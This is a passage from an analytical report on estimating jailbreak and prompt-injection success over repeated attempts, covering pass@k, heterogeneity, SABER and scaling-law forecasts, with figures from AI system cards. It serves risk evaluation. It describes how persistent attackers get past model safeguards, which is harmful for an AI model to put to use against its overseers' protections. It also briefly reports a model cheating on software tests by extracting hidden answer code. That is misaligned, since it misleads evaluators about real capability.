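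But the 5% was an average over different queries, so the formula may not apply. If the model always answers five queries in 100 and always refuses the rest, someone who repeats a randomly chosen query 100 times still has only a 5% chance of an answer. The true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 99.4%.

xAI's safeguards make the lower part of that range more plausible than it would be for refusals by the model alone. The December framework describes AI filters that watch conversations for specific topics and block them. A filter that recognises a topic will probably recognise it again when the user resends the same words, so the tries are unlikely to be independent. An attacker can reword the request, however, and a rewritten query may have a much better chance than the original. xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards),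 as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. If xAI measured the 5% on plain requests, a skilled attacker's rate per try could be well above it, and even 99.4% after 100 tries could be too low.

The expected number of answers is easier to defend than the chance of getting at least one, because it doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are independent. If the rate is 5%, someone who asks 100 different questions similar to those in xAI's set will get five answers on average. How much harm those five could do depends on which questions they answer and whether the attacker also needs answers to the other 95.

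## The case for requiring repeated success

Although one success is enough to leak a file, other harms require repeated successes. For example, an attacker who needs answers to 100 questions gains little from getting five. For these harms, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k tries) overstates the danger. A decision-maker could instead use pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, or set a threshold for the per-attempt success rate so high that only a dependable model crosses it.

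The argument is strongest where the attacker can't retry. An attacker whose first failure would alert the target has only one try, so their chance of success is the per-attempt rate, p. The same applies to each step of a long operation if any failure ends it. Suppose an operation has 20 steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of completing each one. The attacker gets through all 20 with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so a model that looks competent on single steps may be nearly useless for the whole operation.

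Retries weaken this argument considerably. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, the chance of completing a step rises to 99.2%, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 1.2% to 85%. The length of an operation therefore justifies using pass^k only if failed steps can't be retried.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a general argument for reliability. They argue that people trust an aircraft because it flies repeatedly, and that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is good. They have in mind ordinary users, who suffer the consequences of each failure. The argument also applies to attackers for whom failure has serious consequences, but not to an attacker who can leave a script retrying overnight.

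Developers already publish repeated-success rates for ordinary work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. That figure helps an analyst decide how closely to check the model's work, but a defender could learn much less from the same figure on a similar attack benchmark. The average per-attempt success rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if the model always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, to 91%, if every question has the same chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 62.5% to almost 100%.

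Many harms fall between the two measures, because the attacker needs several successes but can afford some failures. The chance of at least m successes in k independent tries is:

- P(at least m successes) = the sum, for i from m to k, of C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k−i)

Pass@k is the case where the attacker needs only one success in k tries (m = 1), and pass^k is the case where every try must succeed (m = k). An attacker who needs five successes and has 30 tries, each with a 20% chance, will get them about 74% of the time. Pass@30 is 99.9% and pass^30 is effectively zero, so neither is a good estimate of that risk. A threat model therefore needs to include the number of successes the attacker requires as well as the number of tries they get.

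### The attacker's measure and the defender's

Advice to use pass^k where reliability matters can backfire unless it is clear whose reliability is meant. Against an attacker who needs one success, the safeguard has to hold every time. If each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, the safeguard's pass^k is (1 − p)^k, which is one minus the attacker's pass@k. Keeping the attacker's pass@k at or below 10% is therefore the same as requiring the safeguard's pass^k to be at least 90%, so two people who seem to disagree about which measure to use may be proposing the same limit. With 50 tries, both rules require the safeguard to stop about 99.8% of individual attempts, which means p can be at most about 1 in 475.

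The roles reverse when the attacker needs every try to succeed, because the defender then has to stop only one:

| What the attacker needs | Attacker's chance | What the defender needs | Defender's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k | Stop every try | pass^k = (1 − p)^k |
| Success on every try | pass^k = p^k | Stop at least one try | pass@k = 1 − p^k |

In each row the two chances add up to 100%. This is true even if the tries influence each other, but the formulas in terms of p then no longer work.

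An evaluator can get the attacker's chance of at least one success by subtracting the safeguard's chance of stopping every attempt from one, but only if every failed attack counts as stopped, whatever the reason it failed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests, refuses 90%, and answers the other 8% with something useless. The attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts (pass@50) is 63.6%, but the chance of 50 refusals in a row is only 0.5%. In the remaining 36% of campaigns, the model answers at least one request but never gives the attacker anything useful. An evaluator who counted only refusals as stops would put the attacker's chance at 99.5% instead of 63.6%.

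### Repeated verdicts on an attack

Another reason to require repeated success is that the judge may mislabel a failed attempt as a success. A threshold decision could then rest on an attack that never worked, and such errors accumulate as the number of tries grows. Repeating the judgement is an obvious precaution.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, measured how much difference this makes. They ran four published attack methods against five open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Google and IBM. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful, served as judges. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned "harmful" every time they queried it, and they compared the success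 rate after one verdict with the rate after ten.

Across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge, the success rate dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points. One method's rate fell from 96% to 80%. A stricter rule can only remove successes, so some drop was expected.

The researchers give an example of how noisy judging could produce a drop of this size. In it, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, each with an even chance of being judged harmful. Judging each response once gives an average success rate of 85%. Judging each response ten times and requiring every verdict to be harmful gives about 70%, because a borderline response has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting that requirement. The measured rate falls by 15 points even though the attack and the responses are the same.

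When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same response the same label, the success rate was the same after ten verdicts as after one in every combination. At temperature 1, the success rate after ten verdicts was 15 to 54 percentage points lower than at temperature 0, and in one case it was 32% instead of 86%. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire decline. The decline is therefore not evidence that attackers need consistency.

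The paper uses k for the number of classifier verdicts, which is easy to mistake for the number of tries. Someone who already has a harmful answer still has it if a classifier later gives a different verdict. Another complaint in the paper is that an attack with a published success rate of 80% may work in only five of ten attempts. An attacker with a 50% chance per try has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, yet a rule that requires all ten to succeed would almost always record a failure. Monteuuis and colleagues are right that an attack that works every time is more dangerous than one that works occasionally, but the difference is small for anyone who can send a request ten times.

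Requiring unanimous verdicts can also miss real successes. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time, with independent errors, all ten verdicts will be harmful for only 60% of such responses. Requiring six harmful verdicts out of ten would catch more than 99.9% of them. It would also reject nearly every harmless response, even if the judge mislabelled each one 10% of the time. A majority rule is therefore usually better for a risk assessment.

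No voting rule corrects an error that the judge makes every time. A judge at temperature 0 gives the same verdict each time, whether it is right or wrong. Ye and colleagues found that a language model used as the only judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their fuller grading system detected. If run ten times, such a judge might miss the same violations each time.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model sometimes passed by cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Running the task again may not help, because a model that finds a shortcut once may well find it again. People have to check how the model got its result, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes using several human reviewers to check suspicious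 runs.

The size of the drop in the Qualcomm study is less certain than its cause. The paper gives the number of harmful requests as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, which at five runs per request means either 50 or 5,000 runs. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval around the 80% success rate would be roughly 67% to 89%, even if the runs were independent. The target models also had relatively limited safety training, and the researchers leave open whether their results apply to proprietary models.

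### How far a reliability bar moves an estimate

Requiring a high per-attempt success rate can lower an estimate of a model's capability several-fold, as with METR's time horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from that time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

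In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the estimate by a factor of more than five. If a developer had set a capability limit at tasks that take an expert one hour, GPT-5 would have exceeded it at the 50% success rate but not at 80%.

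Higher bars would lower the estimate much further. METR's curve is logistic, an S-shape that here depends on the logarithm of the human time. Extending it through GPT-5's two horizons gives:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last two rows come from the formula, not from measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80% figure is also uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore change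 its horizon a lot within that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon.

For stronger models, the 50% horizon is harder to measure than the horizon at a higher success rate. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports. When METR added the model to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and only five are as long as 16 hours (METR, 2026). The 16-hour figure is therefore a lower bound, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how much requiring a higher success rate would reduce the estimate for this model.

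Estimates below 16 hours can be very uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. This is a practical argument for requiring a higher success rate. An 80% horizon may be easier to measure for the strongest models because it falls at a shorter task length, where the suite has more tasks.

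The 16-hour warning applies to the suite that METR was using in May. METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

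An 80% horizon is still a per-attempt measure averaged over tasks of similar length, so the model's chance of success on any one of them can differ from 80%. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so an attacker with six tries at a randomly chosen task would have succeeded at least once about two-thirds of the time. The pass@k formula gives 98% if every run of every task has an independent 50% chance of success.

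## Whether every try has the same chance

The formula was so far off for GPT-5 because the model's success rate differed from task to task. Extra tries add nothing on tasks the model always solves or never solves, so they could help only on the remaining third. Statisticians use the term heterogeneity for such differences in the per-attempt success rate, whether between tasks, prompts or targets. Where it exists, an evaluator can't simply put the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k.

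Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An attack never succeeds on 90 of them and succeeds 20% of the time on the other ten. The average success rate is 2%, for which the formula gives a 63.6% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. But 50 tries at every task would almost certainly break all ten weak tasks and none of the others, so the average pass@50 is only about 10%.

An attacker's chance of succeeding within 50 tries depends on how they choose tasks. Someone stuck with one randomly chosen task has a 10% chance, because nine out of ten tasks are hopeless. Someone who moves to a new random task on every try has a 63.6% chance. Each try has a 10% chance of landing on a weak task and then a 20% chance of succeeding, so it succeeds 2% of the time regardless of earlier results. Someone who knows which tasks are weak can use all 50 tries on one of them and has a 99.999% chance.

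The formula works with an average over things that change at random on every try. Anything that stays the same for all k tries, such as the task, the target or the wording of the attack, has to stay the same in the calculation too, and the averaging comes last:

- new random task on every try: P(all k tries fail) = (1 − average p)^k
- same task for all k tries: P(all k tries fail) = average of (1 − p)^k

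A threat model therefore has to state what the attacker can change between tries, as well as how many tries they get.

### Why the average gives too high an answer

The error for an attacker who stays on one task always goes in the same direction, because pass@k rises more slowly as p increases. With 50 tries, raising p from zero to 2% adds 63.6 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. Raising it from 2% to 4% adds another 23 points, and raising it from 20% to 22% adds almost nothing. A curve that flattens this way is concave. This one is concave for any number of tries, because the second derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is never positive when p is between 0 and 1.

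Jensen's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. Here that means:

- average of [1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)^k

With two or more tries, the formula matches the true average only if every task has the same success rate. With exactly two tries, it overstates the true average by the variance of p across the tasks. In the 100-task example, the formula gives 3.96% for two tries and the true average is 3.6%. The difference of 0.36 percentage points is the variance.

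Fifty tries at each of 100 tasks produce 100 successes on average if the average success rate is 2%. If every task has a 2% rate, those successes are spread over about 64 tasks. In the unequal benchmark, they all fall on ten tasks, about ten on each, and an attacker who needs only one success per task gains nothing from the other nine.

For pass^k the error is reversed, because p^k is a convex curve, one that gets steeper as p rises. In the example, the average chance of succeeding on all of three tries at a task is 0.08%, which is 100 times the 0.0008% that the formula gives for a 2% rate. (The ten weak tasks account for all of it.)

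The formula can understate risk even though it overestimates pass@k. It is too high only for an attacker who can't choose the task. If the attacker can pick a weak task, the formula gives a 63.6% chance of success when the actual chance is 99.999%.

### The formula against developers' own figures

Some developers publish success rates for several numbers of tries, so readers can test the formula. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, the security company Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections (the kind of hidden instructions used in agent hijacking) and other attacks succeeded against the model. Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

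Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a different benchmark because Claude models had come close to the best possible score on the old one. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and builds on the red-teaming competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The table compares the published rates with those the formula predicts from the one-try rate.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured | Predicted if every try is equal |
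|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (new benchmark) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (new benchmark) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (new benchmark) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, as Jensen's inequality implies it will if success rates differ. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the formula would give 2.2% for Opus 5 even if the 0.2% were really 0.15%. The error is small when there are few tries and success is rare, but becomes serious as the predicted value approaches 100%. With a risk limit R of 10%, the verdict on Opus 5 is the same whether it is based on the formula or the measured value. But the formula would wrongly predict that Opus 4.5 wouldn't hold in a third of cases after 100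 tries.

Results up to 100 tries don't determine what happens at 1,000, a difficulty Singh and Singh identified. For example, two different mixtures of cases could produce the Opus 4.5 figures. If 63% of the benchmark's cases had a 7.5% success rate per try and the other 37% had a rate of zero, the results at one, ten and 100 tries would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. If 61% had a rate of 7.65% and the other 39% had a rate of one in 2,000, the results would be 4.7%, 33.7% and 62.9%, which fit just as well. After 1,000 tries, the attacker would still have succeeded in only 63% of cases with the first mixture, but in 76% with the second.

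Interpreting the figures also depends on what changed between attempts. Anthropic doesn't specify, for either benchmark, whether a second attempt repeats the same attack or uses another from the pool. It describes the newer results as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack", which suggests that the attacks vary. If attempts on the old benchmark repeated a fixed attack, some of the 37% that held out may have faced a weak one, and an attacker with access to the whole pool could have succeeded more often.

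### Where the successes fall

Anthropic is more explicit about three other tests in the Opus 5 card. For each one it reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. An automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and the browser test used ten attempts per scenario with attacks by professional red-teamers. These results are for the models with extended thinking, a mode in which they reason before answering, and without additional safeguards:

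| Test | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Predicted share broken if every try is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 67.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 66.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 31.4% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (62.8%) | 97.7% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 8.9% |

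The computer-use result is a real case much like the 100-task example. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came from the 200 attempts at one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker who could choose that scenario would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. An attacker assigned one scenario at random for all 50 tries would have about a 7% chance. Applying the formula to the overall average gives 24%.

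The number of tries can also change how models compare. In the browser test, an attacker with one try is four times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. With ten tries, the attacker breaks 8.5% of scenarios on Opus 5 and 7.0% on Sonnet 5. The gap narrows because the roughly 48 successes against Opus 5 fell in only 11 scenarios, while the 12 against Sonnet 5 fell in nine. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.8 had a lower per-attempt rate without extended thinking than with it (6.21% against 7.14%), yet the attacker broke nine scenarios instead of seven. With only 14 scenarios, that difference could easily be chance, but it shows that an attacker can break more scenarios even when the per-attempt rate is lower.

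The automated attacker in these attempts had learned from the test scenarios, either on earlier models or directly, so the within-scenario rates are averages over a changing set of attacks. Attackers who improve between tries need separate treatment. Even so, the equal-tries formula still doesn't fit the results, since it predicted that about nine of the 14 computer-use scenarios would break.

A developer that has run the test can publish both columns with no extra work. But VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 didn't show how attack success changed with repeated attempts, so readers couldn't make this comparison.

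### Predicting success beyond the number of trials

In their SABER method, Feng and colleagues assume that each request has its own fixed success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This assumption makes a forecast possible when the attacker has more tries than the evaluator has trials. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the distribution's shape, and its average is α / (α + β). When α is small, many of the rates lie close to zero.

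Averaging (1 − p)^k over the beta distribution gives an exact result:

- average chance that all k tries fail = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When k is large, the expression is approximately C × k^(−α), where C is a constant, so the chance that all k tries fail falls far more slowly than (1 − p)^k.

When α = β = 1, every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and the average chance that all k tries fail is 1/(k + 1). For ten tries, this is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% under the equal-tries formula at the same average success rate of 50%. Doubling the number of tries roughly halves the chance that they all fail, rather than squaring it as in the equal-tries formula.

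The next table returns to an average rate of 2% and shows how much the risk depends on how the rates are distributed. The beta column uses α = 0.1 and β = 4.9.

| Tries (k) | Every task at 2% | Beta distribution, average 2% | Ten tasks at 20%, 90 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 22% | 10% |
| 500 | effectively 100% | 38% | 10% |

At five tries the three benchmarks differ by less than three points, and at 500 the answers range from 10% to almost 100%.

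To apply SABER, the evaluator runs n trials of each request and counts the successes. A computer then finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that usually performed best, which Feng and colleagues call anchored, starts from the share of requests that produced no success in n trials and reduces it by the power law:

- predicted failure at k tries = measured failure at n trials × (n / k)^α

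Suppose 40% of requests never succeed in 100 tries and α is 0.3. Increasing the number of tries to 1,000 multiplies the failure rate by (1/10)^0.3, or about 0.5, so the predicted failure rate is 20% and the success rate is 80%. Basing the forecast on a measured failure rate removes β from the formula and partly corrects for success rates that don't quite follow a beta distribution.

### How well the forecast worked

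Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. In forecasting the results of 1,000 tries from 100 trials, SABER had a mean error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. These averages cover 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges.

The simpler method applies the plug-in method to each request separately and averages the results. It allows for heterogeneity, but its estimate was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and matched the measured rate in the other, where every request eventually succeeded. It can underestimate severely when k is ten times n. For example, a request with a 1-in-500 chance of success per try has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 trials. The method then predicts that the request will never succeed, however many tries the attacker makes. In the other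 18% of tests, it predicts near-certain success in 1,000 tries. The prediction therefore averages about 18% over many tests, while the true chance of success in 1,000 tries is 86%.

This is Jensen's inequality again, except that the variation comes from the evaluator's limited trials instead of from the requests. For an attacker who stays on one request, putting a single pooled average into the formula overestimates the risk because it ignores real differences between requests. Using each request's observed rate tends to underestimate the risk because it treats chance differences as real.

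SABER's advantage was clearest where the simpler method did worst. In one such combination, the measured success rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4%, and the simpler method predicted 77.2%. Increasing the trials per request from 50 to 200 reduced SABER's mean error from 2.3 to 1.3 points and the simpler method's from 14.1 to 5.5. With 100 trials per request, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised SABER's mean error to 2.9 points.

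SABER's estimates were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, in one case by six points, so a cautious evaluator would add a margin before comparing an estimate with a threshold. In every combination, the attack eventually succeeded on at least 72% of the requests. The test is therefore good evidence that SABER can distinguish 75% from 90%, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish 2% from 15%, the range in which a decision about a well-defended model is likely to fall.

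The power law also explains why, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack method based on random variation overtook one that used a trained attack model. Between 200 and 1,000 tries, the random method's failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.4%, while the trained attacker's fell only from 33.1% to 24.8%. These figures imply α values of about 0.5 and 0.2, so every tenfold increase in tries cuts the random method's failures by about two-thirds and the trained attacker's by about a third.

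Feng and colleagues also invert the calculation to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 trials per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries for three combinations, compared with measured values of 484, 320 and 223. These errors of up to a fifth are small compared with the uncertainty about k in most threat models.

### What the beta distribution assumes

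SABER assumes that a request's success rate stays constant and that tries are independent given that rate. Feng and colleagues make this plausible by treating each try as a fresh run of the whole process, from writing the attack to judging the response. That doesn't describe an attacker who sends one fixed text 1,000 times or one who learns from failures. The values of α and β also apply only to a particular set of requests, attack method, model and judge. In one case, changing the judge alone moved the measured success rate at 1,000 tries by almost ten percentage points.

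Under a beta distribution, every request also has a nonzero success rate, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. This is wrong if a filter blocks some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed and the success rates of the rest follow a beta distribution. The forecast then levels off at 1 − π.

π is hard to estimate. In 100 trials, a request with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 will produce no successes 99% of the time, so it will usually look the same as one that can never succeed. An attacker with 1,000 tries would have about a 10% chance of succeeding on the first request, and one with 100,000 tries would almost certainly succeed, while neither could succeed on the second. The choice between the two versions of SABER therefore matters most for attackers with many tries, about whom the trials provide the least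 information, and knowing how the safeguard works may be a better guide than the success counts.

### Power laws and exponential decline

The beta distribution is one case of a more general pattern. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that over many tries the chance of failure depends on the requests on which the model is safest. Those are the last to give way, so they make up nearly all the remaining failures. Under a condition on how requests are distributed near that safest extreme, the chance that all k tries fail approaches:

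- C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

μ reflects the lowest success rate of any request. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero, the exponential term disappears, and the attacker's failure rate declines as a power of k. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success, μ is above zero and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum success rate of 1%, that term alone cuts the failure rate to about a third after 100 tries and to less than 1% after 500. ν measures how rare the near-safest requests are, and a higher value makes the failure rate decline faster.

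All three columns of the earlier table are special cases of this expression. When every task has the same success rate, C is 1, ν is zero, and the exponential term is (1 − p)^k. For the beta distribution, μ is zero and ν equals α. When 90 tasks in 100 can never succeed, both μ and ν are zero and the failure rate settles at C = 90%.

Halder and colleagues compared these predictions with results for several open models, with and without published attack methods. Without an attack, the chance of failure declined roughly as a power of the number of samples. With an attack, it declined much faster for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as it would with an exponential term, but stayed close to the power law for a stronger OpenAI model. They suggest that the outcome depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. An attack that slightly raises the risk on most requests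 still leaves some almost perfectly safe, and only a strong enough attack removes those exceptions.

This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a simplified mathematical model of text generation, and comparing one weak model with one strong model can't establish a general rule. The two laws are also hard to tell apart in a short test. If the safest request has a success rate of 0.1%, the exponential term lowers the failure rate by only 10% over 100 tries, which an evaluator could easily miss, but by more than 99% over 5,000 tries. A forecast that extended the power law from the first 100 tries would then badly underestimate the attacker's success, or overestimate it if some requests can never succeed.

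### Forecasting the riskiest queries

The hardest requests determine how many survive a long attack, but the easiest matter more to an attacker who can choose among many requests. They also matter more to a developer whose model will answer far more queries than the developer could test. If one query in 10,000 has a 50% success rate and the rest have none, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including no vulnerable query. Over 100,000 random queries, each sent once, there is a 99% chance of at least one success. The formula would be valid here because every try draws a new query, but the evaluator would probably have measured an average success rate of zero, and the formula would then give a risk of zero.

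Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from queries that almost always fail. They estimate each query's success rate, even if it is minute, and look at how quickly the highest rates rise as they include more queries. Write Q(N) for the success rate that only one query in N exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large N:

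- −ln Q(N) = C × N^(−c)

C and c are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest success rates in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a success rate above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a rate above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then succeed about one time in 60, a far higher rate than any seen in the test.

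Running each query millions of times to measure such low rates would be impractical, so in most of the experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

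The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average it was off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the transformed rates of all the test queries. Most of the rates were so low that the average difference between the forecast and the true value was still less than two percentage points. The direction of the errors is more useful to a risk assessor, and the forecast was too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which relied on typical queries to predict extreme ones.

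Whether a model produces one specific sentence is a poor measure of harm, since it can give the same information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a key term. This is closer to an attacker's experience. Forecasts of the highest success rate were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and they correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to decide whether a model is above or below a limit of 10%.

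They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model answering multiple-choice questions to choose options such as gaining power. The average error was five percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the rate above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

Because the line depends on only ten queries, one unusual query in the test can shift it a lot. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a widely used model may answer billions. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended that far, but no one has checked. They also assume that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker who finds the riskiest query, and can tell that it worked, can keep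 sending it at its own, much higher success rate instead of drawing random ones.

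## Whether the attacker can recognise a success

An attacker who can't tell which attempt worked can't pick out the successful output. Evaluators usually score outputs against an answer key or inspect the test environment afterwards, so their pass@k figures include successes that an attacker might not have recognised. Using pass@k as the attacker's chance of success assumes the attacker can check outputs as well as the evaluator can.

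For many attacks, it is reasonable to assume that the attacker can recognise a success. An exploit either gives access to the target machine or doesn't, and an attacker can test 100 candidates on their own copy of the software to see which work. Other attacks, such as hijacking an agent to leak a file, need no checking because they do harm whether or not the attacker knows which attempt worked.

The assumption that an attacker can recognise a success fails for advice that only an expensive experiment can test. Suppose a novice asks a model 100 times how to fix a failing laboratory procedure and gets 100 plausible answers, one of them right. If the novice can't tell which answer is right and can act on only one, the chance of success is 1%, the same as after asking once.

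Most cases lie in between. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, name code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numerical answers with a key as the few fields with a good automatic check. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that even for code, unit tests can miss unusual cases.

### The ceiling from an imperfect check

Suppose the attacker's check accepts a good output with probability s and a bad one with probability f. The attacker keeps trying until the check accepts something, then acts on it. Each try ends in one of these ways:

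- the output is good and the check accepts it, with probability ps
- the output is bad and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f
- the check rejects the output, and the attacker tries again

Rejections only delay the outcome, so the chance that the accepted output is good is:

- P(good, given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this expression. If p is 1%, s is 90% and f is 5%, then 0.9% of tries produce an accepted good output and 4.95% produce an accepted bad one. The accepted output is therefore good 15.4% of the time, however many tries the attacker makes.

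An attacker with only k tries may run out before the check accepts anything, so their chance of success is lower:

- P(success within k tries) = P(good, given accepted) × [1 − (1 − ps − (1 − p)f)^k]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for independent tries at a single task. The table applies it to the example.

| Tries (k) | Perfect check (pass@k) | Imperfect check, acts on first accepted output | No check |
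|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 15.4% | 1% |

If the risk limit R is 20%, pass@k exceeds it at 23 tries, but the success rate of an attacker with the imperfect check never does. If R is 10%, the imperfect check only increases the number of tries needed to exceed it from 11 to 18.

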